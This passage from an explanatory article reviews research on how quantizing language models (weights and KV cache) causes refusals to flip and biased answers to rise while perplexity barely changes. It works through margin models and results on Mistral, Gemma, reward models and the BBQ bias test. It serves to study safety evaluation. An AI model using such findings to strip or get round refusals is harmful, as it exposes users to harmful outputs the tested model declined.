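# Abrupt safety failures when AI models are compressed, and why smooth quality measures miss them

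## What does it mean for a safety property to fail abruptly when resources are cut?

People often run a cheaper version of a large language model than the one its developer tested for safety. The cheaper version may use fewer bits per number, have fewer parameters, read less of the conversation, or do less computation before each answer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) reports one such case in Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. With its attention cache stored in 4 bits per number instead of 16, the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. Its perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

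A case like this raises the question of whether safety behaviour declines gradually as resources shrink or fails suddenly past some point. It also raises the question of whether the quality checks that operators already run would reveal the loss. Answering one question does not answer the other, though the word "abrupt" tends to make them easy to confuse.

### What operators cut, and why

People compress models mostly to save memory and increase speed. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary hardware, lists the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 at 14.96 GiB and 29 generated tokens per second with 16 bits per weight. A build that averages 4.9 bits per weight takes 4.58 GiB and generates 72 tokens per second, but processes the prompt slightly more slowly. (A build is one reduced copy of a model, made by one method with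 one set of settings.)

The pressure to compress models grows with their size. *How low-bit inference enables efficient AI* (Badri and Shaji, 2026), from the file-storage company Dropbox, describes open models that have reached a trillion parameters, with matching demand for memory, computing power and energy. Red Hat (2026) reports that a 4-bit format cuts the weight storage of a 235-billion-parameter model about 3.3 times. Large models can now also do arithmetic in 4-bit formats. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training and running them in NVIDIA's 4-bit format at close to 16-bit accuracy.

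Besides its weights, a model keeps in memory a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token, which it reads to produce each new one. This store, the KV cache, grows with the conversation and at long contexts takes more memory than anything else, so operators keep it in fewer bits too. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 ICML abstract, call this a production default in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for serving models.

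"Resource reduction" here covers quantization, pruning, distillation, compaction and thinking budgets. Quantization rounds a model's numbers to a small set of values, while pruning deletes parameters. Distillation trains a smaller student model on a larger one's outputs. Compaction replaces an agent's earlier conversation with a summary, and a thinking budget caps the tokens a reasoning model may use before it must answer.

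### How quantization works

The simplest and most common kind is uniform quantization, which, as the survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes it, divides a numerical range into equal intervals. Take a group of numbers whose largest and smallest members lie a distance R apart. With b bits there are 2^b available values and so 2^b − 1 steps between them, each of size

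s = R / (2^b − 1)

The quantizer rounds each number to the nearest available value and stores only that value's index. To recover the approximate number later, the program multiplies the index by s and adds back the offset. *OneComp* (2026) notes that the error is at most half a step for a number inside the range. A number outside the range is set to the nearest end, so its error can be larger.

For numbers between −1 and 1, so that R = 2, the arithmetic runs as follows:

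| Bits | Steps | Step size | Largest rounding error | What 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

*LIRQuant* (2026) starts from the relation that the average squared error grows with the square of the step. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies that error by about 4.6, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by another 5.4. Bit width is therefore a misleading scale for the disturbance to the model, which multiplies with each bit removed.

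Rounding error also depends on how many numbers share one range. Suppose a group lies between −1 and 1 except for a single value of 10. R is now 11, the 4-bit step grows to 0.73, and only three or four levels cover all the ordinary values. Quantizers limit this damage by giving each channel (one coordinate of the vectors), each token or each small block of numbers its own step size, but this requires storing more step sizes. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can therefore differ considerably.

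The common formats and methods are these:

- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format. Its builds carry names such as Q4_K_M and usually mix several precisions, so that the build named Q2_K averages 3.2 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B, not 2.
- GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so as to minimise the error in each layer's output, using second-order information about how errors in different weights interact.
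- AWQ rescales weights before rounding them, so that the channels with the most influence on the model's activations lose least.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format whose levels spread out as numbers get larger; it comes in two variants, e4m3 and the coarser e5m2, and serving programs offer both for the KV cache.
- NF4 has sixteen unevenly spaced levels, which follow the bell-shaped distribution that weights tend to have.

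*Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) compares several of these schemes. GPTQ and AWQ both need sample text to determine which errors matter. For example, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) used 128 passages of 512 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Such text contains no requests that the model would need to refuse.

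### How developers train refusal and how researchers test it

After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Developers then teach it to decline harmful requests, chiefly by two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second model to score them. Quantization usually comes after this training, with no further training to repair what the rounding disturbs. Xu and colleagues warn that because refusal is a behaviour and not a likelihood, a quantized model may predict harmless text as well as before and still comply with a request that its 16-bit version would decline.

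To measure refusal, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it declines. AdvBench has 520 such requests, and Xu and colleagues used 320 direct requests from another set, HarmBench. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on both, so testers add sets that expose over-refusal. XSTest combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them. Some studies also test other safety properties, such as truthfulness with TruthfulQA or social bias with BBQ.

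Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so a second model normally labels each as refusal or compliance. Two studies checked how reliable these labels are. Xu and colleagues had two people label 200 replies without knowing which model or bit width had produced them, and their automated judge, WildGuard, agreed with the final human labels on 94%. Using the human labels instead changed the measured losses by at most two percentage points. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, had one model relabel 11,470 replies that another had judged. The two models agreed on 91.1% of the AdvBench replies but only 73.8% of the TruthfulQA replies. Matching replies against typical refusal phrases is much less reliable. For one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the automated judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

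So the judge could account for a loss of one or two points, but not one of fifteen or ninety. The labelling rules cause a subtler problem. The human labellers in Xu and colleagues' check counted garbled text as refusal because it gives no harmful help. Under that rule, a model so damaged that it produces nonsense still counts as refusing, so refusal rates at very low bit widths need to be checked against the replies themselves.

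### Measures of quality and of change

Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to the actual tokens x₁, x₂, … of a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

A value of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two models directly. Let pₜ(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v at position t, and qₜ(v) the probability that the reduced copy gives to it, with both models reading the same preceding text. Over T positions,

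KL = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability metrics from distance metrics. Capability metrics, such as perplexity and benchmark accuracy, score the reduced model against a text or an answer key. Distance metrics, such as KL divergence and counts of changed answers, compare it with the original model. KL divergence is zero only when the two models give identical probabilities. An operator who wants a drop-in replacement for a tested model needs to know the distance. A capability score can stay level while the distance grows, because gains on some inputs offset losses on others.

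For refusals, the most direct distance metric is the conditional flip rate:

conditional flip rate = (requests that the original refuses and the reduced copy answers) / (requests that the original refuses)

The 15.2% for Mistral-7B is a rate of this kind. It counts only changes from refusal to compliance, and it is easy to misread as a fall in the overall refusal rate. The overall rate went from 63.1% to 61.9%, because nearly as many requests moved from compliance to refusal. The 4-bit cache produced a lot of churn (decisions that changed in either direction) but very little shift (net change in the refusal rate). Churn still matters to anyone relying on the original model's safety tests, because the reduced model answers some requests that the original refused. But this is a different and much milder kind of damage than a general loss of refusal.

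### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Writers on this subject use "abrupt", or words like "collapse" and "phase transition", to mean three different things, and the kind and strength of evidence differ for each.

A safety rate can have a threshold, where it is nearly intact at one resource setting and largely gone at the next. In Xu and colleagues' cache experiments, Gemma-2-9B's conditional flip rate rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits. Yi-1.5-9B's rose more steadily, from 1.3% at 8 bits to 5.4% at 4 bits, 20.1% at 3 bits and 83.1% at 2 bits. Showing a threshold requires a series of builds that differ in only one setting, and such series are short. There are no measurements for Gemma between 3 and 2 bits, where the rounding step more than doubles, so its refusals may have disappeared at a true cliff or along a steep but smooth slope.

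A single decision may switch although the average hardly moves. This is a flip, and here the evidence is plentiful. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. (The count leaves out answers that changed from one wrong option to another.) The same thing happens token by token. The documentation for llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool gives these figures for GGUF builds of Llama 3 8B, against the 16-bit model on Wikipedia text:

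| Build | Rise in perplexity | KL divergence | Positions where the most likely token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 0.001 | 2.3% |
| Q6_K | 0.3% | 0.005 | 4.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 0.031 | 8.1% |
| Q2_K | 56% | 0.445 | 28.9% |

Compression to Q4_K_M, a popular choice, raises perplexity by less than 3% but changes about one token choice in twelve. Felicio studied 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models and found that, for a given model and text, the share of changed tokens grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halves the share of changed tokens.

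Flips are not spread evenly across answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that 4-bit quantization reduces confidence most on answers the full model was already unsure of. Each flip is abrupt by construction, since a reply either refuses or complies, but many flips can still add up to a smooth curve. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of a model one after another, the number of changed answers rose almost linearly. The presence of flips is therefore not evidence of a threshold.

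Finally, a safety measure may change while a quality measure stays steady. Such a failure is abrupt only from the operator's point of view, because the quality measure gave no warning. Kadadekar searched 51 builds of six models for cases where text quality stayed within two percentage points of the original, or improved, while refusal fell by at least ten. Nine builds qualified, with refusal losses between 12 and 68 points. In the worst, a GPTQ build of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the main quality score rose by 8 points. Seven of the nine were GPTQ or AWQ builds tested only at 4 bits, so they establish the mismatch between quality and safety but don't show how refusal declines as precision is reduced. None of the models had more than about seven billion parameters, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

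An abrupt safety failure can still show up in a quality measure. When Gemma-2-9B stopped refusing harmful requests at 2 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.7 to about 2,589, and no operator who checked that number would have deployed the build.

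## How can a small change in the numbers flip a refusal?

Rounding slightly changes almost every number in a model, so the scores the model computes change slightly too. But a reply either refuses or complies, and whether it switches depends on how close the original model was to the opposite choice and how far rounding moved it toward that choice.

### The margin model

Suppose a model refuses a request when its margin m, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, is positive. Rounding changes the margin by some amount ε, so the compressed model's margin is m + ε. If m = 4, the compressed model still refuses when ε = −3 but complies when ε = −5.

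For a given build and request, ε is essentially a fixed number, because the same rounded weights produce it each time. It resembles noise only in that it varies from one request to the next without an obvious pattern. The simplest assumption is that these changes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, whatever the margin. Its standard deviation, σ, is the noise scale. A decision then flips with probability

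P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of margin to noise matters, so a margin of 40 under noise of 20 is no safer than a margin of 4 under noise of 2.

### Removing one bit at a time

Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding step. If the noise in the margin grows in proportion, σ roughly doubles too. The table compares two hypothetical sets of refusals, both with an average margin of 4. In one set every margin is exactly 4, and in the other the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 8.

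| Noise scale σ | Flipped, all margins equal to 4 | Flipped, margins spread from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 16% | 20% |
| 8 | 31% | 32% |
| 16 | 40% | 40% |

On a test of 520 harmful requests, all of which the original model refuses, the equal margins would produce no flips at σ = 1, then about 12, 83 and 160 in the next three builds. A tester who stopped after the first build would report that quantization is harmless. The noise grows by the same factor at every step, but the flips seem to start suddenly because every refusal in this set has a margin of 4, and none flips until the noise is large enough to cancel that margin.

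The spread-out set always contains some refusals that are close to flipping, and at first its flip rate doubles when σ doubles. Felicio derives the general rule that, for small noise, the flip rate is about the density of margins at zero times half the average size of the change. The average is halved because only a change towards the boundary can flip a decision. The spread-out set has a density of 1/8 per unit of margin, and the average size of a Gaussian change is about 0.8σ, which gives the 5% and 10% in the table.

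### Why centred noise cannot remove most refusals

Both columns approach 50% but never reach it. A change that is equally likely to go up or down goes towards compliance half the time, and it flips the refusal only if it is also larger than the margin. Each refusal therefore has less than a 50% chance of flipping, so the expected loss from any set of refusals stays below half, however large σ becomes. This limit applies only to choices between two options. A next-token choice has thousands of options, and in Felicio's experiments 94 to 100% of token choices changed with 2-bit weights.

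The model also limits how steep a collapse can be. If 0.8% of refusals flip at 3 bits, and σ grows by the same factor as the rounding step (7/3) on the way to 2 bits, the flip rate can reach at most about 15%, and only if all the margins are equal. Xu and colleagues' Gemma-2-9B went from 0.8% to 91.8% when its cache went from 3 bits to 2, far beyond both this limit and the 50% limit. Noise that grew much faster than the rounding step could exceed 15% but not 50%. For most refusals to disappear, the changes have to push in one direction, or the computation has to break down in some other way.

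### Narrow margins and sharp collapse

Xu and colleagues use the same model to explain why some collapses are sharper than others. In their proposition on margin-dependent collapse, an AI model refuses request x when the margin m = w · h(x) − θ is positive, where h(x) is the vector of activations for x, w is a fixed vector of weights and θ is a cut-off. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of h(x) adds noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖ to the margin, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The conditional flip rate is the average of Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖)) over the requests that the original model refuses.

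How quickly this average rises depends on a margin scale γ. If a share p of the margins lies below γ, and the density of margins never exceeds a constant divided by γ, then flips are negligible while the noise is well below 0.6γ. Once the noise is well above 1.5γ, the flip rate is at least a quarter of p. The transition therefore happens over a range of noise whose width is proportional to γ. Xu and colleagues conclude that narrow refusal margins produce sharp collapses, with Gemma-2-9B as their example.

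The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because each bit removed multiplies the noise rather than adding a fixed amount. Raising the noise from 0.6γ to 1.5γ multiplies it by 2.5, whatever γ is, and this takes the removal of a little over one bit. Halving every margin would make the collapse happen about one bit earlier, but no more sharply. On the scale of bits, sharpness depends on how widely the margins spread relative to their average, as in the table above.

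The same difficulty affects their heuristic argument. They reason that if refusal depends on a single layer, the margins will be similar, whereas if L layers contribute independently, the spread of the margins grows with the square root of L and the transition widens. But if each layer also adds to the average margin, that average grows in proportion to L. The spread then shrinks relative to the average, and the transition becomes steeper when measured in bits.

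### Why refusal may be exposed

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the opening of a reply largely determines the rest. After "I can't help with that", the model is unlikely to give a set of instructions. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that safety training mainly affects the first output tokens. Refusal therefore depends on a few token choices. A build that changes one token choice in twelve mostly changes wording, but a change at the start of a reply to a harmful request can determine whether the model refuses.

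Refusal also seems to depend on very little of a model's internal state. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates it. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and a direction is a fixed combination of that vector's coordinates. It is tempting to conclude that so small a target must be fragile, but a small target also catches little noise. Xu and colleagues' own analysis makes this point. If noise falls evenly on all dimensions, the ratio of signal to noise within the refusal directions equals the ratio for the whole vector multiplied by

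α = (signal energy per dimension in the refusal directions) / (average signal energy per dimension)

Refusal is more vulnerable to damage than the rest only when α is below 1. To explain a 100- to 1,000-fold gap between damage to refusal and damage to perplexity, α would have to be between 0.01 and 0.001. The proof assumes such values without deriving them.

Later evidence complicates the single-direction account. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) measures, prompt by prompt, how far the internal states of 4-bit chat models and their 16-bit originals point along the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, this projection fell by 0.80 when the reply had to begin with a compliant opening, and the model's behaviour shifted accordingly. When the model chose its own opening, the projection fell further, by 1.42, but behaviour did not shift. The margin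 model could explain this if margins are wider when the model chooses its own opening. The Llama-3.2-3B results are harder to explain, because the projection moved the opposite way from the prediction in the build whose behaviour changed most. The analysis is correlational, so the refusal direction may well matter, but an operator cannot tell from a measured shift along it whether refusals will flip.

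### A test on reward models

Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback, are a cleaner test than chat models because they output a single number. Developers also use them to pick the best of several answers. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using four 4-bit quantizers: plain rounding to nearest, GPTQ, NF4 and a 4-bit floating-point format. The test set, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. The margin is the better answer's score minus the other's, and a flip is a change in the margin's sign. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav calculated σ from the differences between the original and quantized margins, without fitting it to the flips.

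Between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped, depending on the model and quantizer. As the formula predicts, the flips were concentrated at small original margins, with 89 to 100% of them below 2σ in every combination of model and quantizer. Larger models had fewer decisions in that range. Under NF4, the share of decisions below 2σ fell from 24.9% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and the flip rate on RewardBench fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

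The formula was less accurate about how many decisions would flip, predicting too many in all 30 combinations tested. On pairs not used to estimate σ, the smallest model under NF4 flipped 7.5% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 11.8%, and the largest flipped 1.2%, compared with a predicted 2.1%. Shewale and colleagues do not explain why the predictions were too high. Part of the reason may be that the changes in margin had heavier tails than a bell curve, so a few large changes inflated σ while most were smaller than it suggests. The formula ranks decisions by risk no better than the margin alone, since dividing every margin by the same σ leaves their order unchanged.

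Under NF4, the benchmark accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model barely changed, from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 119 decisions flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The flips balanced even though right and wrong decisions near the boundary were not equally common. On a larger set that included adversarial pairs, about three quarters of this model's decisions within 2σ of the boundary had been right, but the wrong ones flipped more than twice as often.

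Changes in refusal decisions often don't cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and noise has a 10% chance of flipping each decision. On average, the model loses 9.5 refusals and gains 0.5, so its refusal rate drops by nine points even though every decision was equally likely to flip. When a model refuses nearly every request in a test set, almost all the flips are lost refusals.

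The study also shows that σ depends on more than the average rounding error. On the same Llama model, GPTQ's error in layer outputs was about a third of that from plain rounding, yet GPTQ flipped 9.2% of decisions, compared with 7.0% for plain rounding. A method that minimises average error can still leave a large error in the one combination of numbers that determines the decision.

The formula failed on some generative judges, which are chat models that name the better answer by writing "A" or "B". The margin for these judges is the difference between the two tokens' scores. The formula predicted too few flips in two of six combinations, slightly in one and badly in the other. Plain rounding flipped 37.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions, while the formula predicted 23.6%. The extra flips were in decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ, which Gaussian noise should almost never flip. A refusal is more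 like a judge's verdict than a reward score, because chat models produce both refusals and verdicts by choosing tokens. The formula's good fit on reward models is therefore only limited evidence that it would work for refusals.

### Where flips fall in other models

Token choices can nevertheless follow the curve closely. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests this on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With weights and activations in 4 bits, about half of the near ties flipped (47% of choices with a margin below 0.1 on LLaDA and 51% on Dream). A Gaussian curve with one fitted scale differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.8 on Dream. The models were solving school mathematics problems and had no reason to refuse. Felicio's data on ordinary text also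 support centred noise, since across 372 compressed or perturbed copies, a median of 50.4% of the changes at fragile positions went towards the boundary.

Compression mostly flips decisions the model was unsure about, but it occasionally flips confident ones. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, examined a model that picks answers to fixed questions. The 16% of questions on which it gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 contained 86% of the flips caused by NVIDIA's 4-bit format and all of those caused by an 8-bit build. But the NVIDIA build also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. When a failure is rare and serious, these few confident flips matter more than the average fit.

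Changes in social bias also depend on the original model's uncertainty. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the aggregate bias score stayed level. Responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

If thin margins are what matter, a model's occasional mistakes at full precision should be a clue, though an unreliable one, to where quantization will do damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers this explanation for errors in agents that call software tools. In a simulation of a telephone company's customer service, 19.5% of the calls made by the 16-bit Gemma-4-31B named a tool outside its list. At 4 bits the figure was 38.3%, and only 0.18% of those calls used a name that the 16-bit model had never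 produced. Qwen-3.6-27B, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, hardly changed. But a second Gemma-4 model began at nearly the same error rate as the first, 19.3%, and rose only to 23.1%. The error rate before quantization doesn't show how many of the correct decisions lie close to the boundary or how much noise the quantizer will add.

### Noise, shrinkage or a shift

Centred noise is not the only way to describe what rounding does to margins. A more general description is

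m′ = c·m + b + η

where η is the remaining noise, c stretches or shrinks all the margins and b moves them all in one direction. The simple model sets c = 1 and b = 0. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose instead that quantization shrinks margins, with c usually below 1, and that the fitted line predicts flip rates for 16 language models. *HiFA4* (2026), on attention computed in 4 bits, reports a pattern that fits: the gap between the two leading options moved towards zero even on questions that the original and both 4-bit versions answered correctly.

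Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the proposal on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a question and picks one of several named options. They fitted the line at each bit width:

| Bits | Slope c | Offset b | Spread of η | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
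| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

As precision drops from 6 bits to 3, the spread of the noise nearly doubles with each bit removed, much as assumed in the worked example. The slope stays close to 1, so Laya's margins hardly shrink. However, a downward offset grows, and at 3 bits the flip rate nearly triples instead of doubling. Part of the offset probably arises because the margins were measured by comparing the original choice with whichever other option scored highest after rounding. With several other options, noise alone will usually raise the score of one of them. Laya is a small encoder, not a chat model, so the result limits the shrinkage account but doesn't refute it for the language models that Wu and colleagues studied.

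Shewale and colleagues found strong shrinkage in their smallest reward model under plain rounding, with a slope of 0.62, and almost none in the largest. Adding a slope and an offset to the formula improved its predictions of held-out flips in only 17 of 30 combinations, so accounting for shrinkage does not reliably improve the forecast.

A refusal with a margin of 4 and noise of 2 has a 2.3% chance of flipping. Halving the margin raises that to 16%, but no amount of shrinkage can raise it above 50%, because the margin stays positive. An offset of −6 to the original margin raises it to 84%. Explaining the loss of more than half of refusals therefore requires something like an offset towards compliance. Such an offset should also make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, whereas centred noise would turn some harmless answers into refusals.

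At very low bit widths, even this description can fail. Xu and colleagues report that with a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55% of the unsafe XSTest requests it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe requests rose from 2% to 85%. A single offset can't move the two groups in opposite directions, though some of the new "refusals" may be garbled text that the judge counted as declining. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways quantization damages a model. In signal degradation, the patterns of computation survive but accumulated error makes the information less precise, whereas in computation collapse the patterns break down. The margin model can describe signal degradation because it assumes that the compressed model still computes roughly what the original did.

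## What happens to safety when model weights are stored in fewer bits?

Early studies of quantized weights found little damage at 4 bits or more. *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models* (2023) tested learning from examples, step-by-step reasoning and instruction following. Models scored about as well at 8 and 4 bits as at 16, and badly at 2. Hong, Duan and colleagues examined trustworthiness in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, cite that work as finding that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression, and that compression can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse as well as weaken it.

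Much of this earlier view has held up for average scores. Researchers have since followed individual answers, compared more quantizers and read what models write at very low precision, with less reassuring results. Few of these studies cover enough precision levels to show whether the decline is gradual or abrupt.

### Five precision levels on one bias test

The most detailed series of tests concerns social bias. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) at 16 (BF16), 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, using the same quantizer throughout so that only the bit width changed. The test was 12,148 questions from BBQ in which the context doesn't contain the answer. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is forgetful. The correct reply is always that one cannot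 tell. The other two options each name one of the people, so one of them fits a stereotype.

Each model answered every question five times with different random seeds, for a total of 911,100 answers. Rath and Maliakkal call a question unbiased if the BF16 model never chose the stereotyped option in its five runs, and newly biased if the compressed model chose it at least once. The last row of the table gives the size of the rounding step relative to 8 bits, calculated from the formula for uniform quantization.

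| Share of unbiased questions that became biased | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Rounding step (8 bits = 1) | 1 | 4 | 17 | 36 |

A question counts as changed if the model chooses the stereotype in just one of five runs, so a few questions would count by chance if the BF16 model were simply tested again. Rath and Maliakkal don't report such a repeat. Chance can't explain much of the 3-bit result, though, because the 8-bit models had as many chances to change an answer at random and stayed below 1%. The changed answers were also consistent. Across all the questions that Phi had originally answered without bias, its 3-bit version chose the stereotype in 19.5% of runs, and it did so at least once on 21.1% of the questions. The questions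 that changed therefore got the stereotyped answer in about nine out of ten runs.

### Gradual change or a threshold?

Rath and Maliakkal describe the pattern as a dose-response relationship, based on a logistic regression of stereotyped answers on bit width. The coefficient is −0.0205 per bit, so each bit removed multiplies the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 1.02. The result is highly significant, but the regression cannot show the shape of the decline because it assumes that every bit has the same effect on the log-odds. If the rate of stereotyped answers stayed level down to 4 bits and then jumped at 3, the coefficient would also be negative.

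The fit is not especially good either. If BF16 counts as 16 bits, going down to 3 bits takes thirteen steps, and a factor of 1.02 per step multiplies the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 1.3. The measured averages, 17.5% stereotyped answers at BF16 and 24.2% at 3 bits, imply a factor of 1.5. More of the change happens at the low end than a constant effect per bit would produce, and Rath and Maliakkal describe a critical threshold between 4 and 3 bits.

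The decline is better measured against the size of the rounding step than against the bit count. If margins are spread fairly evenly near the boundary, the margin model predicts that flips grow in proportion to the step while the noise is small. The step grows 36-fold from 8 bits to 3. Over the same range, the share of newly biased questions grew about 20-fold in Mistral, 42-fold in Phi and 60-fold in Qwen, although the Qwen figure is rough because it starts from a rounded 0.1%. Over the whole range, the decline therefore looks much like a smooth response to rounding noise that multiplies with each bit removed.

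The final reduction, from 4 bits to 3, multiplies the rounding step by 2.1 but the number of newly biased answers by 2.7 in Qwen, 3.2 in Mistral and 6.2 in Phi. Only Phi's jump is large enough to suggest a threshold, and Phi's overall quality had also worsened by then, with perplexity up 83%. Qwen and Mistral show an accelerating decline without a clear break. At 3 bits, all three models still gave unbiased answers to most of the questions they had originally answered without bias, so none meets the definition of a threshold.

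Hua and colleagues found slower growth in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. In their comparison, 4 to 6 times as many responses changed at 4 bits as at 8, although the rounding step is 17 times as large. They pooled several quantization methods, so it is hard to attribute the ratio to bit width alone.

Perplexity did not consistently signal new bias. Rath and Maliakkal's abstract reports that it rose by less than 3% at 4 bits for all three models, but their results show increases of 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 27.5% for Qwen and 10.2% for Mistral, yet Mistral developed new biases on nearly three times as large a share of questions as Qwen did.

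### More stereotyped, or less able to abstain?

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models revert to stereotypes learned before their safety training. Their averages support only part of this, because the models abstained less often but their new guesses split almost evenly between stereotyped answers and answers that run against the stereotype. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, a loss of 13.3 percentage points. Stereotyped answers gained 6.7 points. Since each question has three options, the other 6.6 points must have gone to the answer that runs against the stereotype.

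Mistral is a partial exception. At 3 bits it chose the stereotyped option more than a third of the time, which is more often than random guessing would, but it was already the most biased of the three models. On questions where the original models favoured the stereotype, the rate of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Noise that changes answers in both directions would produce this pattern. The net rate rises because far more questions start out unbiased than biased.

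*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar split between measures. In comparisons of the probabilities a model gave to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, quantization moved the preference towards 50%, or no preference. But stereotyping increased in the answers that models generated. A model can thus lose some of its underlying preference for stereotypes and still produce more of them, if it also becomes less cautious about answering.

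Answer format matters in newer models too. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that quantized models still refuse harmful requests and choose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but introduce stereotypes in roughly one in four open-ended answers, in all eight languages tested. In the BBQ series, by contrast, multiple-choice answers did change. One possible reason is model size, since the *QuantiBias* tests include 27-billion-parameter models and Rath and Maliakkal's largest had about seven billion. If so, multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the problem in the larger models that operators have most reason to compress.

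Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* attributes the selective damage to the sample text that some quantizers use. This text is chosen to preserve capability and doesn't indicate which weights matter for avoiding bias. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain rounding uses no sample text and also changes biased answers.

### Two 4-bit builds can differ more than 4 bits and 2

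The quantization method can affect refusals as much as the number of bits does. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) applied four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. AWQ and QUIK round weights to evenly spaced levels, though QUIK leaves the most influential weights unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM use vector quantization, which replaces each group of weights with the closest entry in a table of stored patterns and so works better than rounding at 2 bits.

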